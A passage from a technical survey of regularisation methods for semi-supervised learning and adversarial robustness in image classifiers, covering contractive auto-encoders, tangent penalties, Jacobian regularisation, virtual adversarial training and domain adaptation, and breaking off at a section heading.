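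Leaving out high-entropy inputs may make training more stable, but it weakens the link to low-density separation. The inputs with the highest entropy are those closest to the boundary, and a large number of them is evidence that the boundary runs through a dense region. A method that ignores them can lower entropy on the remaining inputs without moving the boundary to a sparser region.

Another option is to maximise the mutual information between inputs and predicted classes, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. A network that puts everything in one class scores zero, because both terms are zero. To score well, it has to make confident predictions and spread them over several classes. This removes the incentive to collapse, but favouring a spread can be wrong for a batch in which nearly all the images belong to one class.

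## Contractive penalties

Entropy minimisation makes predictions more certain at the examples but does not limit how abruptly they change between examples. Contractive penalties restrict the rate of change by adding the size of the network's Jacobian at the training points to the training objective. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs, or of the features it computes, with respect to its inputs. Calculating the penalty requires no labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

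### The contractive auto-encoder

An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an image x into a list of features h(x), and its decoder turns the features back into an image r(x). If there are as many features as pixels, the network can copy images perfectly without learning anything about them, so researchers add a constraint.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, penalised the sensitivity of the features to the input. Their method minimises

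Σ over the training images [ L(x, r(x)) + λ‖J(x)‖² ]

where L is the reconstruction error, J(x) contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of these derivatives (the squared Frobenius norm).

Each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels passed through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which flattens out near 0 and 1. The derivatives of feature j are

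h_j(1 − h_j) × W_j

where W_j contains the feature's weights. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights or by moving features towards 0 or 1. The factor h_j(1 − h_j) is 0.25 for a feature at 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one at 0.99. With a linear encoder only the weights matter, and the penalty is ordinary weight decay.

Rifai and colleagues initialized a classifier with the trained encoder, which had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The classifier's error on MNIST was 1.14%, compared with 1.78% when initialized from an ordinary auto-encoder. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the errors were 47.9% and 55.5%, respectively. Initializing from an auto-encoder trained to remove random noise from MNIST digits worked almost as well, with an error of 1.18%, and that auto-encoder's features were also fairly insensitive to small changes.

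### Which directions remain

The penalty alone would make the features constant, because constant features have a Jacobian of zero. But constant features carry no information about the image, so reconstruction would fail. For good reconstruction, the features have to change in the directions in which images differ.

A linear auto-encoder shows the balance exactly. Suppose that the decoder uses the same weights as the encoder and that the data vary independently in several directions at right angles. In a direction where the data have variance v, let the encoder multiply changes by w. The decoder multiplies them by w again, so a fraction 1 − w² of each change is lost. This direction adds

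v(1 − w²)² + λw²

to the average objective, and the best choice is w² = 1 − λ/(2v), or zero if v is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the encoder multiplies changes by 0.97 in a direction with variance 1 and by 0.71 in a direction with variance 0.1. In every direction with variance below 0.05, it ignores changes completely.

A nonlinear encoder can stay sensitive to different directions at different images. If the data lie near a manifold, they vary appreciably only along its tangent directions at each point. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, conclude that the contractive penalty removes the features' sensitivity to movements off the manifold but leaves them sensitive to movements along it.

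A singular value decomposition of J(x) gives a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular vectors, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the features respond to it. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the contractive auto-encoder had fewer large singular values than the other auto-encoders, and its values fell more steeply. The leading singular vectors are then an estimate of the tangent space, the set of all tangent directions at x.

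This estimate depends on how much the data vary in a direction, not on whether that variation is meaningful. If every photograph contained strong random speckle, the encoder would have to preserve the speckle to reconstruct the images. But meaningful variation that is rare could fall below the threshold and disappear from the features.

The estimate also applies only at the training points. A second-order variant, the CAE+H, therefore adds the term

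γ × average of ‖J(x) − J(x + ε)‖²

where ε is a small random perturbation and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the Jacobian from changing between an image and its surroundings, without the cost of calculating second derivatives. Takhanov, Abylkairov and Tezekbayev (2023), in *Autoencoders for a Manifold Learning Problem with a Jacobian Rank Constraint*, interpret it as a limit on the curvature of the learned manifold, since the tangent space turns quickly where a surface is strongly curved.

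### The Manifold Tangent Classifier

Nothing so far involves classes. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai and colleagues used the estimated tangent directions to train a classifier in three steps:

1. Train a stack of CAE+H encoders without labels, each on the features from the one before.
2. At each training image, calculate the Jacobian of the last encoder's features with respect to the pixels, and store its leading singular vectors as tangent directions.
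3. Add an output layer and train the whole network on the labelled images, with a penalty on changes in its output o along the stored directions.

For a training image x with tangent directions u, the penalty in step 3 is

Σ ‖(∂o/∂x) u‖², summed over the directions u

Simard and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty, called tangent propagation, in 1992. They specified the directions by hand, for example as small shifts and rotations of a digit. The Manifold Tangent Classifier learns them from the data instead.

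The gains from the last step are clearest on MNIST, because Rifai and colleagues also trained the same network without the tangent penalty.

| Labelled images | Ordinary network | Contractive encoder, no tangent penalty | Manifold Tangent Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81% | 13.47% | 12.03% |
| 600 | 11.44% | 6.30% | 5.13% |
| 1,000 | 10.70% | 4.77% | 3.64% |
| 3,000 | 6.04% | 3.22% | 2.57% |

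With 100 labels, most of the reduction in error came from the encoder. With all the labels and 15 tangent directions per image, a two-layer version had an error of 0.81%, compared with 1.04% without the tangent penalty, a difference of 23 of the 10,000 test images. A basic convolutional network, whose design builds in knowledge of the layout of images, had an error of 0.95%.

The evidence from other data is weaker. On Forest Cover, a dataset of map measurements for predicting forest type, the classifier's error was 3.13%, compared with 3.46% for the best earlier method. However, there is no comparison without the tangent penalty, so the improvement could be due to the encoders.

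The only test on CIFAR-10 used a nearest-neighbour classifier that could move each image along its estimated tangent plane before measuring distance. With 1,000 training images, this raised accuracy from 25.4% to 26.5%. For the Reuters news articles, Rifai and colleagues only showed some tangent directions, which corresponded to adding or removing related words.

### What the tangent penalty assumes

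Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the manifold hypothesis. Step 3 also relies on natural clustering, because it assumes that the class should not change along the manifold. If photographs of people form a continuous manifold on which age varies, ageing is a tangent direction. The output of a classifier with a cut-off at 40 must change along that direction near a photograph of someone aged 39, and the penalty would discourage that change.

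Rifai and colleagues found that most of the learned tangents leave the class unchanged, and they take this as a sign that different classes have separate manifolds. But small steps from a training image test only whether the class is locally constant. Such steps would also leave the class unchanged almost everywhere on the evenly filled ring, where the two classes meet without a gap.

The penalty does favour a boundary in a sparse region, though, and a one-dimensional manifold shows how. Let t be the position along it, and suppose that the output o(t) has to rise from 0 at one labelled example to 1 at another. With unlimited data, the penalty is proportional to

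∫ p(t) (do/dt)² dt

By the calculus of variations, the tangent penalty is smallest when p(t) × do/dt is constant, so the slope of the output is inversely proportional to the density. Between the means of the two Gaussians with a = 3, the output would change 45 times as fast at the sparse midpoint as at either mean. The penalty therefore encourages the learned boundary to lie where inputs are rare (claim B), but it is still an assumption that the true classes also change there.

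The penalty doesn't limit sensitivity in the normal directions. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, the data lie on the horizontal axis, and the output is 1,000 times the vertical coordinate. Moving along the data doesn't change the output, so the penalty is zero, but a vertical step of 0.001 changes the output by 1. The contractive auto-encoder's penalty does reduce sensitivity in the normal directions, but it applies only in step 1, and supervised training in step 3 can restore that sensitivity.

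Derivatives are also a poor guide to longer movements on a curved manifold. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that a straight line in pixel space approximates the movement of a shifted image well only when the shift is very small. They study methods that randomly alter an image, for instance by shifting or distorting it, and penalise any change in the network's output. For tiny alterations, this is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian in the directions of the alterations, but larger alterations can follow the curve of the manifold. If the alteration is instead random noise in every pixel, the method approximates a penalty on the whole Jacobian and ignores the manifold's shape.

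### A lower bound on boundary distance

A limit on the slope of a classifier's output can guarantee a minimum distance from the decision boundary if the limit holds in every direction and over a large enough region. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves such a bound for each input.

Suppose that the network assigns x to class c. For any other class j, the gap is

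g_j(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x)

The answer can change from c to j only if the perturbation reduces this gap to zero. Along a straight line of length d, the gap can shrink by at most d times its largest rate of change on the way. If no rate within a distance R of x exceeds M_j, the perturbation must therefore be at least g_j(x)/M_j long, or else leave the region. This gives

boundary distance ≥ the smaller of R and g_j(x)/M_j

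for the class j with the smallest ratio, which is often the one with the second-highest score. R can take any value. A larger R raises the cap on the guarantee, but it may also raise M_j by including steeper places.

The maximum rate at which the gap can change depends on the norm used to measure the attack. For L2 perturbations, it is the Euclidean length of the gap's gradient. For L-infinity perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel at once in the most damaging direction. With 3,072 inputs, this sum can be up to about 55 times the Euclidean length.

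If the gap is 6, the bound guarantees that no L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 succeeds as long as the rate stays below about 191 per unit. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues measured had an average rate more than twice that, so the guarantee does not cover the usual attack budget. The network may still resist an attack on a particular image, because the bound gives only a minimum distance.

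The bound is exact for linear scores. With the two Gaussians at a = 3, the best classifier's score gap is 18 at a class mean and has a slope of 6 everywhere, so the bound is 18/6 = 3, the correct distance. Multiplying all scores by ten would multiply both the gap and its slope by ten, leaving the bound unchanged. A classifier therefore can't increase the bound just by inflating its scores, the shortcut that undermines entropy minimisation.

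Hein and Andriushchenko stress that the slope needs to be small only near the input. A good classifier has to change its answer somewhere, so a limit based on its steepest point would be needlessly pessimistic. In their experiments, local limits on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They calculated these limits for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and warn that the computation required grows quickly with more layers.

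### Why small slopes at the training points are not enough

The bound uses the largest slope in a region around x, whereas a Jacobian penalty usually measures the slope only at x. Suppose a training image has a gap of 6 and the network is flat up to a distance of 0.01, but the gap then falls to −6 over the next 0.001. The penalty at the image is zero, yet the boundary is only 0.0105 away, about a third of the usual L-infinity budget.

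Contractive auto-encoders show a milder form of this pattern. Rifai and colleagues compared the features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with those of random points at increasing distances from the images. For most auto-encoders, the average change in the features per unit of distance fell as the distance grew. For the contractive auto-encoder it rose at first, so the features were least sensitive right next to the data. Saturated features make this possible, since a feature near 0 or 1 barely changes close to the image but can have large weights and so change quickly further away.

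Gradients at the training images are also a poor guide to gradients at new ones. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found a striking difference between the gradients on training and test images. They suggest that, away from the training set, networks may revert to the kind of gradients they had before training. They prove that before training, the sensitivity of common architectures to L-infinity attacks grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions.

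Applying the penalty to probabilities instead of scores creates another difficulty, because the slope of a probability nearly vanishes wherever the network is confident. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, work this out for Gaussian classes. At a = 3, the slope of the ideal probability is 1.5 at the boundary but less than one ten-millionth at a class mean, although the score is equally steep at both. A small probability Jacobian at a training point may therefore show only that the network is confident there.

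A penalty on the Jacobian of the scores avoids this problem, but dividing every score by ten makes the Jacobian ten times smaller without moving the boundary. The ordinary training loss counteracts this shrinking because it is lower when the gaps between scores are large, but a fall in the Jacobian norm still does not measure distance to the boundary.

### Effects on robustness

The oldest penalty of this type is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise. It adds the squared gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues connected it to adversarial examples with a first-order approximation. The worst L2 perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about

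ε × ‖∂L/∂x‖

so training on very small L2 attacks is nearly the same as penalising the length of the loss gradient. (Double backpropagation penalises the square of this length, but both terms reduce the same quantity.) They report that gradient penalties also gave some protection against attacks that take many steps. The approximation becomes less reliable as ε grows, and the loss gradient is tiny for confident predictions.

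Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, extended the contractive auto-encoder to whole classifiers and called the results deep contractive networks. Penalising the full Jacobian took too much computation at the time, so they penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately. This is stricter than necessary. If one layer multiplies changes by 10 and the next by 0.1, the two together leave the size of a change the same, yet the penalty on the first layer is large.

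They tested four MNIST networks with a version of Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which looks for a small perturbation that makes a network predict a chosen wrong class. They then compared the networks' average distortion, which measures how much the successful attacks changed the pixels.

| Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, contractive | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive |
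|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Auto-encoder features | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attacks needed 8% to 27% more distortion but still fooled the contractive networks on 100% of images. Adding random noise to the inputs and hidden layers during training gave much of the same benefit without the penalty, raising the required distortion to 0.099 for the network with layers of 200 units.

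Gu and Rigazio also tried cleaning attacked images with a separate auto-encoder before classifying them. This corrected at least 90% of the errors, but only when the attack targeted the classifier alone. When they attacked the auto-encoder and the 100-unit classifier as a single network, the distortion needed to fool it was 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone, so the defence made the system easier to fool.

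The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that many stronger attacks had appeared since these tests. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) reports that later researchers also criticised the layer-by-layer penalty for lowering clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

Hoffman and colleagues made it practical to penalise the full Jacobian of the scores. Calculating the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class. They instead estimated its squared norm from a single pass with a random combination of the scores, which gives the correct value on average. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

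On MNIST, the contractive penalty cut the average Jacobian norm on test images from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0 and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% but also raised the norm to 184.2, so a network can generalise better while becoming more sensitive to its input.

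Hoffman and colleagues measured robustness with two attacks. Projected gradient descent took repeated steps of 1/255 and could change each pixel by up to 32/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack, run on 1,000 test images, searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. The penalised networks resisted both attacks better than ordinary networks did, and on MNIST they also outperformed an adversarially trained network. However, that network's adversarial training was weak, using only single-step attacks of at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

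The distance needed to fool a network grew much less than the Jacobian norm fell. Hoffman and colleagues state that the penalty could typically double this distance without much loss of clean accuracy. Doubling a very small distance can still leave it well within the usual attack budget. On CIFAR-10, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave mixed results against projected gradient descent. Their Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some images for a larger network, but they attribute this to untuned settings, so the failures are not evidence of robustness. None of these tests used an ensemble such as AutoAttack.

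Hein and Andriushchenko penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores, which is closer to what their bound requires. They report that this increased both the guaranteed distances and the size of the perturbations attacks needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. In their view, an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them.

Panahi and colleagues aimed for a related pattern inside the network by fine-tuning a classifier for the two interlocking crescents so that its hidden features changed fastest near the learned boundary. Accuracy barely changed. But the crescents have only two input dimensions, while the manifold of photographs has thousands of normal directions in which a sharp change could lie close to the data.

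## Training against worst-case small changes

A Jacobian penalty measures how steeply a network's outputs change at an example, so the penalty can be low even if the network's prediction changes a short distance away. Virtual adversarial training checks the prediction at a set distance from each example, in the direction where the prediction changes most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), combined it with entropy minimisation.

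### How virtual adversarial training works

Ordinary adversarial training needs labels, because the attack aims to lower the probability of the correct class. Miyato and colleagues replaced the label with the network's own current prediction, which is available for every input. For each example x, labelled or not, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the predicted class probabilities at x.
2. Find the perturbation r, with an L2 norm of at most ε, that changes these probabilities most.
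3. Adjust the weights to bring the prediction at x + r closer to the prediction at x, treating the prediction at x as fixed.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change:

D(r) = Σ p(c|x) log [p(c|x) / p(c|x + r)], summed over the classes c

D(r) is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they diverge. Training minimises the usual loss on the labelled examples plus α times the largest D(r) for each example, averaged over all examples.

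Step 2 cannot simply follow the gradient of D. At r = 0 the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature instead. For small r,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The worst direction is the one with the greatest curvature, the leading eigenvector of H. For a CIFAR-10 image H has more than nine million entries, but power iteration finds this eigenvector without calculating them. It starts from a random direction d and multiplies it by H, which stretches the part of d along the leading eigenvector most. The gradient of D a tiny step away from x, in direction d, is proportional to Hd, so each multiplication takes one backward pass through the network.

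Power iteration normally needs many repetitions, but here one was enough. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 14.18% with one multiplication, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The two-class case shows why. If z is the difference between the scores, p the probability of the first class and g the gradient of z with respect to the input, then

D(r) ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(g·r)²

Multiplying almost any direction by H then gives a multiple of g, so one multiplication is enough to find the worst direction. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest was much larger than the second largest in their experiments, and warn that this may not hold for other data or networks.

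For small ε, the method therefore penalises the squared slope of the score, weighted by p(1 − p). Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, show that the method also reduces to a Jacobian penalty for small perturbations if a different measure of change replaces the divergence. With a larger ε, the perturbation can cross a boundary that cannot be detected from the slope at x.

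### Worst-case and random changes

Miyato and colleagues compared their method with random perturbation training, which leaves out the power iteration and uses a random perturbation of length ε.

| Task | Test error, random changes | Test error, worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56% | 14.87% |
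| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.30% | 5.81% |

Without either penalty, networks trained with all the labels had error rates of 1.11% on MNIST and 6.67% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training can also lower the error on unaltered images, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST. Its lowest error on MNIST in Miyato and colleagues' tests was 0.71%, so replacing the true label with the network's own prediction did not raise the error.

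The size of the penalty may not explain why random changes do so much worse. In the two-class formula, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image gives an average penalty 3,072 times smaller than the worst perturbation does, but a larger α could make up for that. Random perturbations also make the training gradient noisier. To test whether this noise explains the difference, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step on MNIST and chose the best α. Random changes still did worse. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage of worst-case changes to taking the maximum, which applies the penalty where the network is most sensitive.

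### Why the method complements entropy minimisation

A network can minimise entropy and still change its prediction abruptly between examples. The score that zigzagged between +10 and −10 at examples 0.001 apart had almost no entropy. However, its virtual adversarial penalty with ε = 0.001 is almost 10, because a perturbation of that size can move nearly any example to a neighbour with the opposite prediction.

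The virtual adversarial penalty has the opposite weakness. A network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere has a penalty of zero but the highest possible entropy. Both penalties are low only when predictions are confident at the examples and nearly constant within distance ε of each one.

The combination also prevents a network from lowering the total indefinitely by inflating its scores. Suppose that a one-dimensional score crosses zero at t with slope w, and that the input density p(t) hardly changes nearby. For a steep slope, the entropy penalty is about 3.3 × p(t)/w, while the virtual adversarial penalty grows roughly as p(t) × wε². With equal weights, the sum is smallest when w is about 2/ε, where it comes to

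about 3 × ε × p(t)

At this point, changing the slope cannot lower the sum, so the boundary has to move to where inputs are rarer, as low-density separation requires.

The combination still needs labelled examples to identify the correct gap and to stop the classifier from assigning every input to one class, which would make both penalties zero.

In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, adding the entropy term to virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN with 1,000 labels.

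### Evidence from domain adaptation

In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) tested the combination on a harder problem. The network has labelled images from one source, such as handwritten digits, but only unlabelled images from the target, such as photographed house numbers. The labels do not show where the target classes are, so training relies heavily on the cluster assumption for the target images.

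Their first method, VADA, minimises

source classification loss + λ_d × feature matching + λ_s × V(source) + λ_t × [V(target) + H(target)]

where V is the virtual adversarial penalty and H the mean entropy. Feature matching trains the network to give source and target images similar features, so that a second network cannot tell them apart. Shu and colleagues point out that this is a weak constraint for a flexible network, which could match the two sets of features while pairing up the wrong classes.

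The second method, DIRT-T, starts from the trained VADA network, stops using the source images and continues to reduce V + H on the target images. It also penalises large changes in the network's predictions from one stage to the next. The table gives accuracy on the target images.

| Source → target | Feature matching | With entropy | With entropy and V (VADA) | VADA, then DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
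| MNIST → MNIST on coloured backgrounds | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 90.1% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 97.5% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.3% | not reported |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

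Adding V improved accuracy on six of the seven tasks, all except CIFAR-10 to STL-10. STL-10 has a very small training set, which Shu and colleagues say makes the entropy hard to estimate and DIRT-T unreliable. When they left V out of both stages, final accuracy on MNIST to SVHN was 68.6% instead of 76.5%.

These gains are indirect evidence for claim A, because moving the boundary into a gap improves accuracy only if the classes change there. But to choose the settings for each task, Shu and colleagues used 1,000 labelled target images, which a user without target labels would not have.

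The gains also depended on starting close to the right boundary. Without the penalty on changing predictions, accuracy fell immediately when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10. From SVHN to MNIST, accuracy rose at first, but large jumps in the predictions coincided with sharp drops in accuracy. Shu and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty does less harm on MNIST because its clusters are easier to identify.

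### Small steps and neighbouring classes

The 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, uses natural clustering to justify this kind of training. If different classes occupy separate manifolds, a small step from one manifold should not reach another, so the network should give the same answer before and after the step. Ghosh and Thiery add that penalising changes in the output helps spread the known labels along each manifold. In their experiments, though, averaging the penalty over all examples, labelled and unlabelled, worked poorly when labels were scarce. Averaging it separately over the two groups kept the unlabelled examples from outweighing the labelled ones.

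The textbook's argument holds only if the gap between the manifolds is wider than the step, so low density between them is not enough. In semantic segmentation, sliding a patch by one pixel can change its class, so even a very short step can move an input from one class to another.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018) raise a related objection in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*. For most of the 500 CIFAR-10 images they examined, the nearest image of another class was closer than the nearest image of the same class, or about as close. A ball around an image could therefore contain images from other classes, and a good classifier would have to change its answer inside the ball.

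Whether this happens depends on ε. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 2.83 apart in the L2 norm, so a ball of smaller radius around a training image contains no training image from another class. Miyato and colleagues transformed the images before training, so their values of ε are not distances in pixel space, but they got their best CIFAR-10 results with perturbations that left the images barely recognisable. The objection is plausible for perturbations that large, even though the method still lowered the error.

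### Treating tangent and normal directions separately

Yu and colleagues treat tangent directions, which run along the data manifold, separately from normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. They assume that an observed image is a point on the manifold plus noise, and that class probabilities change smoothly along the manifold. They use one penalty for the worst tangent perturbation and another for the worst normal perturbation, each with its own size limit. They also include an entropy term.

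The tangent directions come from a generative model that turns a short list of coordinates into an image. The model's derivatives with respect to these coordinates span the estimated tangent space, and a modified power iteration finds the worst direction within it. Finding the worst normal direction exactly would take too much computation, because it must be at right angles to every tangent direction. Yu and colleagues therefore discourage overlap only with the worst tangent perturbation already found, so their "normal" perturbation can still contain movement in other tangent directions.

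The experiments compared the full method with versions that had only one of the two penalties, and with virtual adversarial training in all directions. The figures are test errors.

| Penalty | Fashion-MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 27.69% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent only | 26.45% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal only | 27.83% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
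| Tangent and normal | 23.35% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

Using both penalties gave the lowest error on all three datasets. The tangent penalty helped more on CIFAR-10 and the normal penalty more on SVHN, so neither kind of direction accounts for the whole benefit. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 figures in the first row are Miyato and colleagues' published results, and Yu and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images differently.

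The method also depends on how well the generative model captures the manifold, since the true manifold of photographs is unknown. On an artificial problem with two concentric rings, one per class, and six labelled points, virtual adversarial training had an error of 23.80%. The rings were 0.2 apart, so a perturbation of 0.1 towards the other ring was enough to reach the midpoint. The tangent-normal method had an error of 12.45% when an auto-encoder estimated the rings, and no errors when Yu and colleagues supplied the true rings and added the entropy term.

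### Confident outputs and false robustness

Lower error on unaltered images does not show that a network is robust to small changes. Miyato and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on perturbed images, but only on virtual adversarial examples generated from those same networks. The network trained with their method made far fewer errors than one trained without it, as long as the images remained recognisable.

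When the perturbations were large enough to make images unrecognisable, however, the ordinary network kept its original answer more often. Miyato and colleagues consider this behaviour unnatural. The result also suggests that the attack was weak, since a strong attack fools an ordinary network on almost every image with a far smaller perturbation.

Very confident outputs can make a weak attack fail completely. Suppose that an attack follows the gradient of the training loss, and that z is the correct class's lead over the only other class. The loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), and the length of its gradient with respect to the input is

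‖∇z‖ / (1 + exp(z))

| Lead z | Factor 1/(1 + exp(z)) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |
| 60 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |

The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at z = 120 the computer rounds the factor to zero, which makes the gradient zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the method leaves the image unchanged. The evaluation then counts the image as robust.

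Multiplying all scores by 20 turns a lead of 6 into a lead of 120 without moving the boundary. Every image is as close to an error as before, but the attack can no longer find the direction that leads to it. Larger scores lower the entropy, so entropy minimisation encourages this scaling. Virtual adversarial training counteracts it near the boundary, but its search for the worst-case change weakens when outputs saturate, because the curvature also contains the factor p(1 − p). Once the change in the probabilities is smaller than the rounding error, the calculated direction is mostly noise.

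An attack can avoid this problem by following the gradient of z instead of the loss, because rescaling the scores changes the length of this gradient but not its direction. Other attacks don't use the tested network's gradient at all. They search by trial and error or reuse perturbations that fool another network. A simple way to check an attack is to remove the size limit. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the cat with a truck, so an attack that still fails is not working properly.

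Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the wider problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) describes the field's history as a game of cat and mouse in which stronger attacks quickly defeated new defences.

### Robust accuracy and unlabelled data

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, even against strong attacks, but it is incomplete. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Attacks caused about three quarters of its errors, and the rest were already present on unaltered images. Most of the remaining error is therefore a failure of stability, meaning that the prediction changes within a ball around the image. Finding errors on unaltered images requires labels, but checking stability does not, so networks can also be trained for stability on unlabelled images.

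In 2019, three papers reported that unlabelled data improve robustness. In one of them, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and treated the other training images as unlabelled. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 percentage points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. They also added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, an uncurated collection, and improved on the best earlier result by 4 points.

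Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) reached the same general conclusion in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Zhai and colleagues (2019) supported it with a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. The theorem shows that, with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier for a mixture of Gaussians is almost as easy as learning an ordinary one.

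Robustness takes so much data partly because adversarial training covers only a ball around each example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls can leave most of the region around the manifold uncovered when the codimension is high. In their example, two classes lie on parallel flat sheets of dimension k, separated by a distance of 2. The ideal boundary runs halfway between them, and the classifier should withstand every L2 perturbation of length ε < 1.

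Suppose that every point on a sheet is within δ of a training example. A perturbed point can then be √(δ² + ε²) from the nearest example in its class. Balls of radius 1, the largest that do not cross the ideal boundary, are sure to cover it only if

δ ≤ √(1 − ε²)

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only that the point is closer to its own class's example than to the other sheet, which is at least 2 − ε away. This gives

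δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

The number of examples needed to cover a sheet grows as (1/δ)ᵏ. With ε = 0.5 and k = 20, training on balls therefore needs about 18,000 times as many examples to guarantee the same robustness.

The theorem assumes that a network trained on balls may do anything outside them. Real networks generalise to some extent beyond their training balls, so their disadvantage may be much smaller than the theorem suggests. Nearest-neighbour classification is also not a practical alternative for photographs, because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35.5%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the balls with Voronoi cells, training networks on perturbations within the region closer to each example than to any other. They report a large improvement over earlier methods on MNIST but only competitive results on CIFAR-10.

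Each additional image, labelled or not, adds another ball. A generative model could supply as many images as the training can use, but their balls would help only if the images lay close to the real manifold and had the right classes. Kumar and colleagues found this hard to ensure. When they converted real images into a generative model's coordinates and back, a considerable fraction changed class, although a modified training objective reduced the problem. Such a mistake would be serious in adversarial training, because the network would learn the wrong class for the whole ball around the image.

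## How a classifier can be wrong just off the data manifold

Ordinary training fits a network's outputs on the data manifold but leaves them largely unconstrained just off it. The decision boundary can therefore pass close to the data while staying in nearly empty space. In that case, claim B holds because the learned boundary lies where inputs are rare, but claim C fails because the boundary is not far from the data. Researchers disagree about why the boundary is so close. Some think the directions off the manifold carry no information about the class, and networks never learn to ignore them. Others think these directions carry weak but real evidence about the class, which networks use.

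### Weights that training never changes

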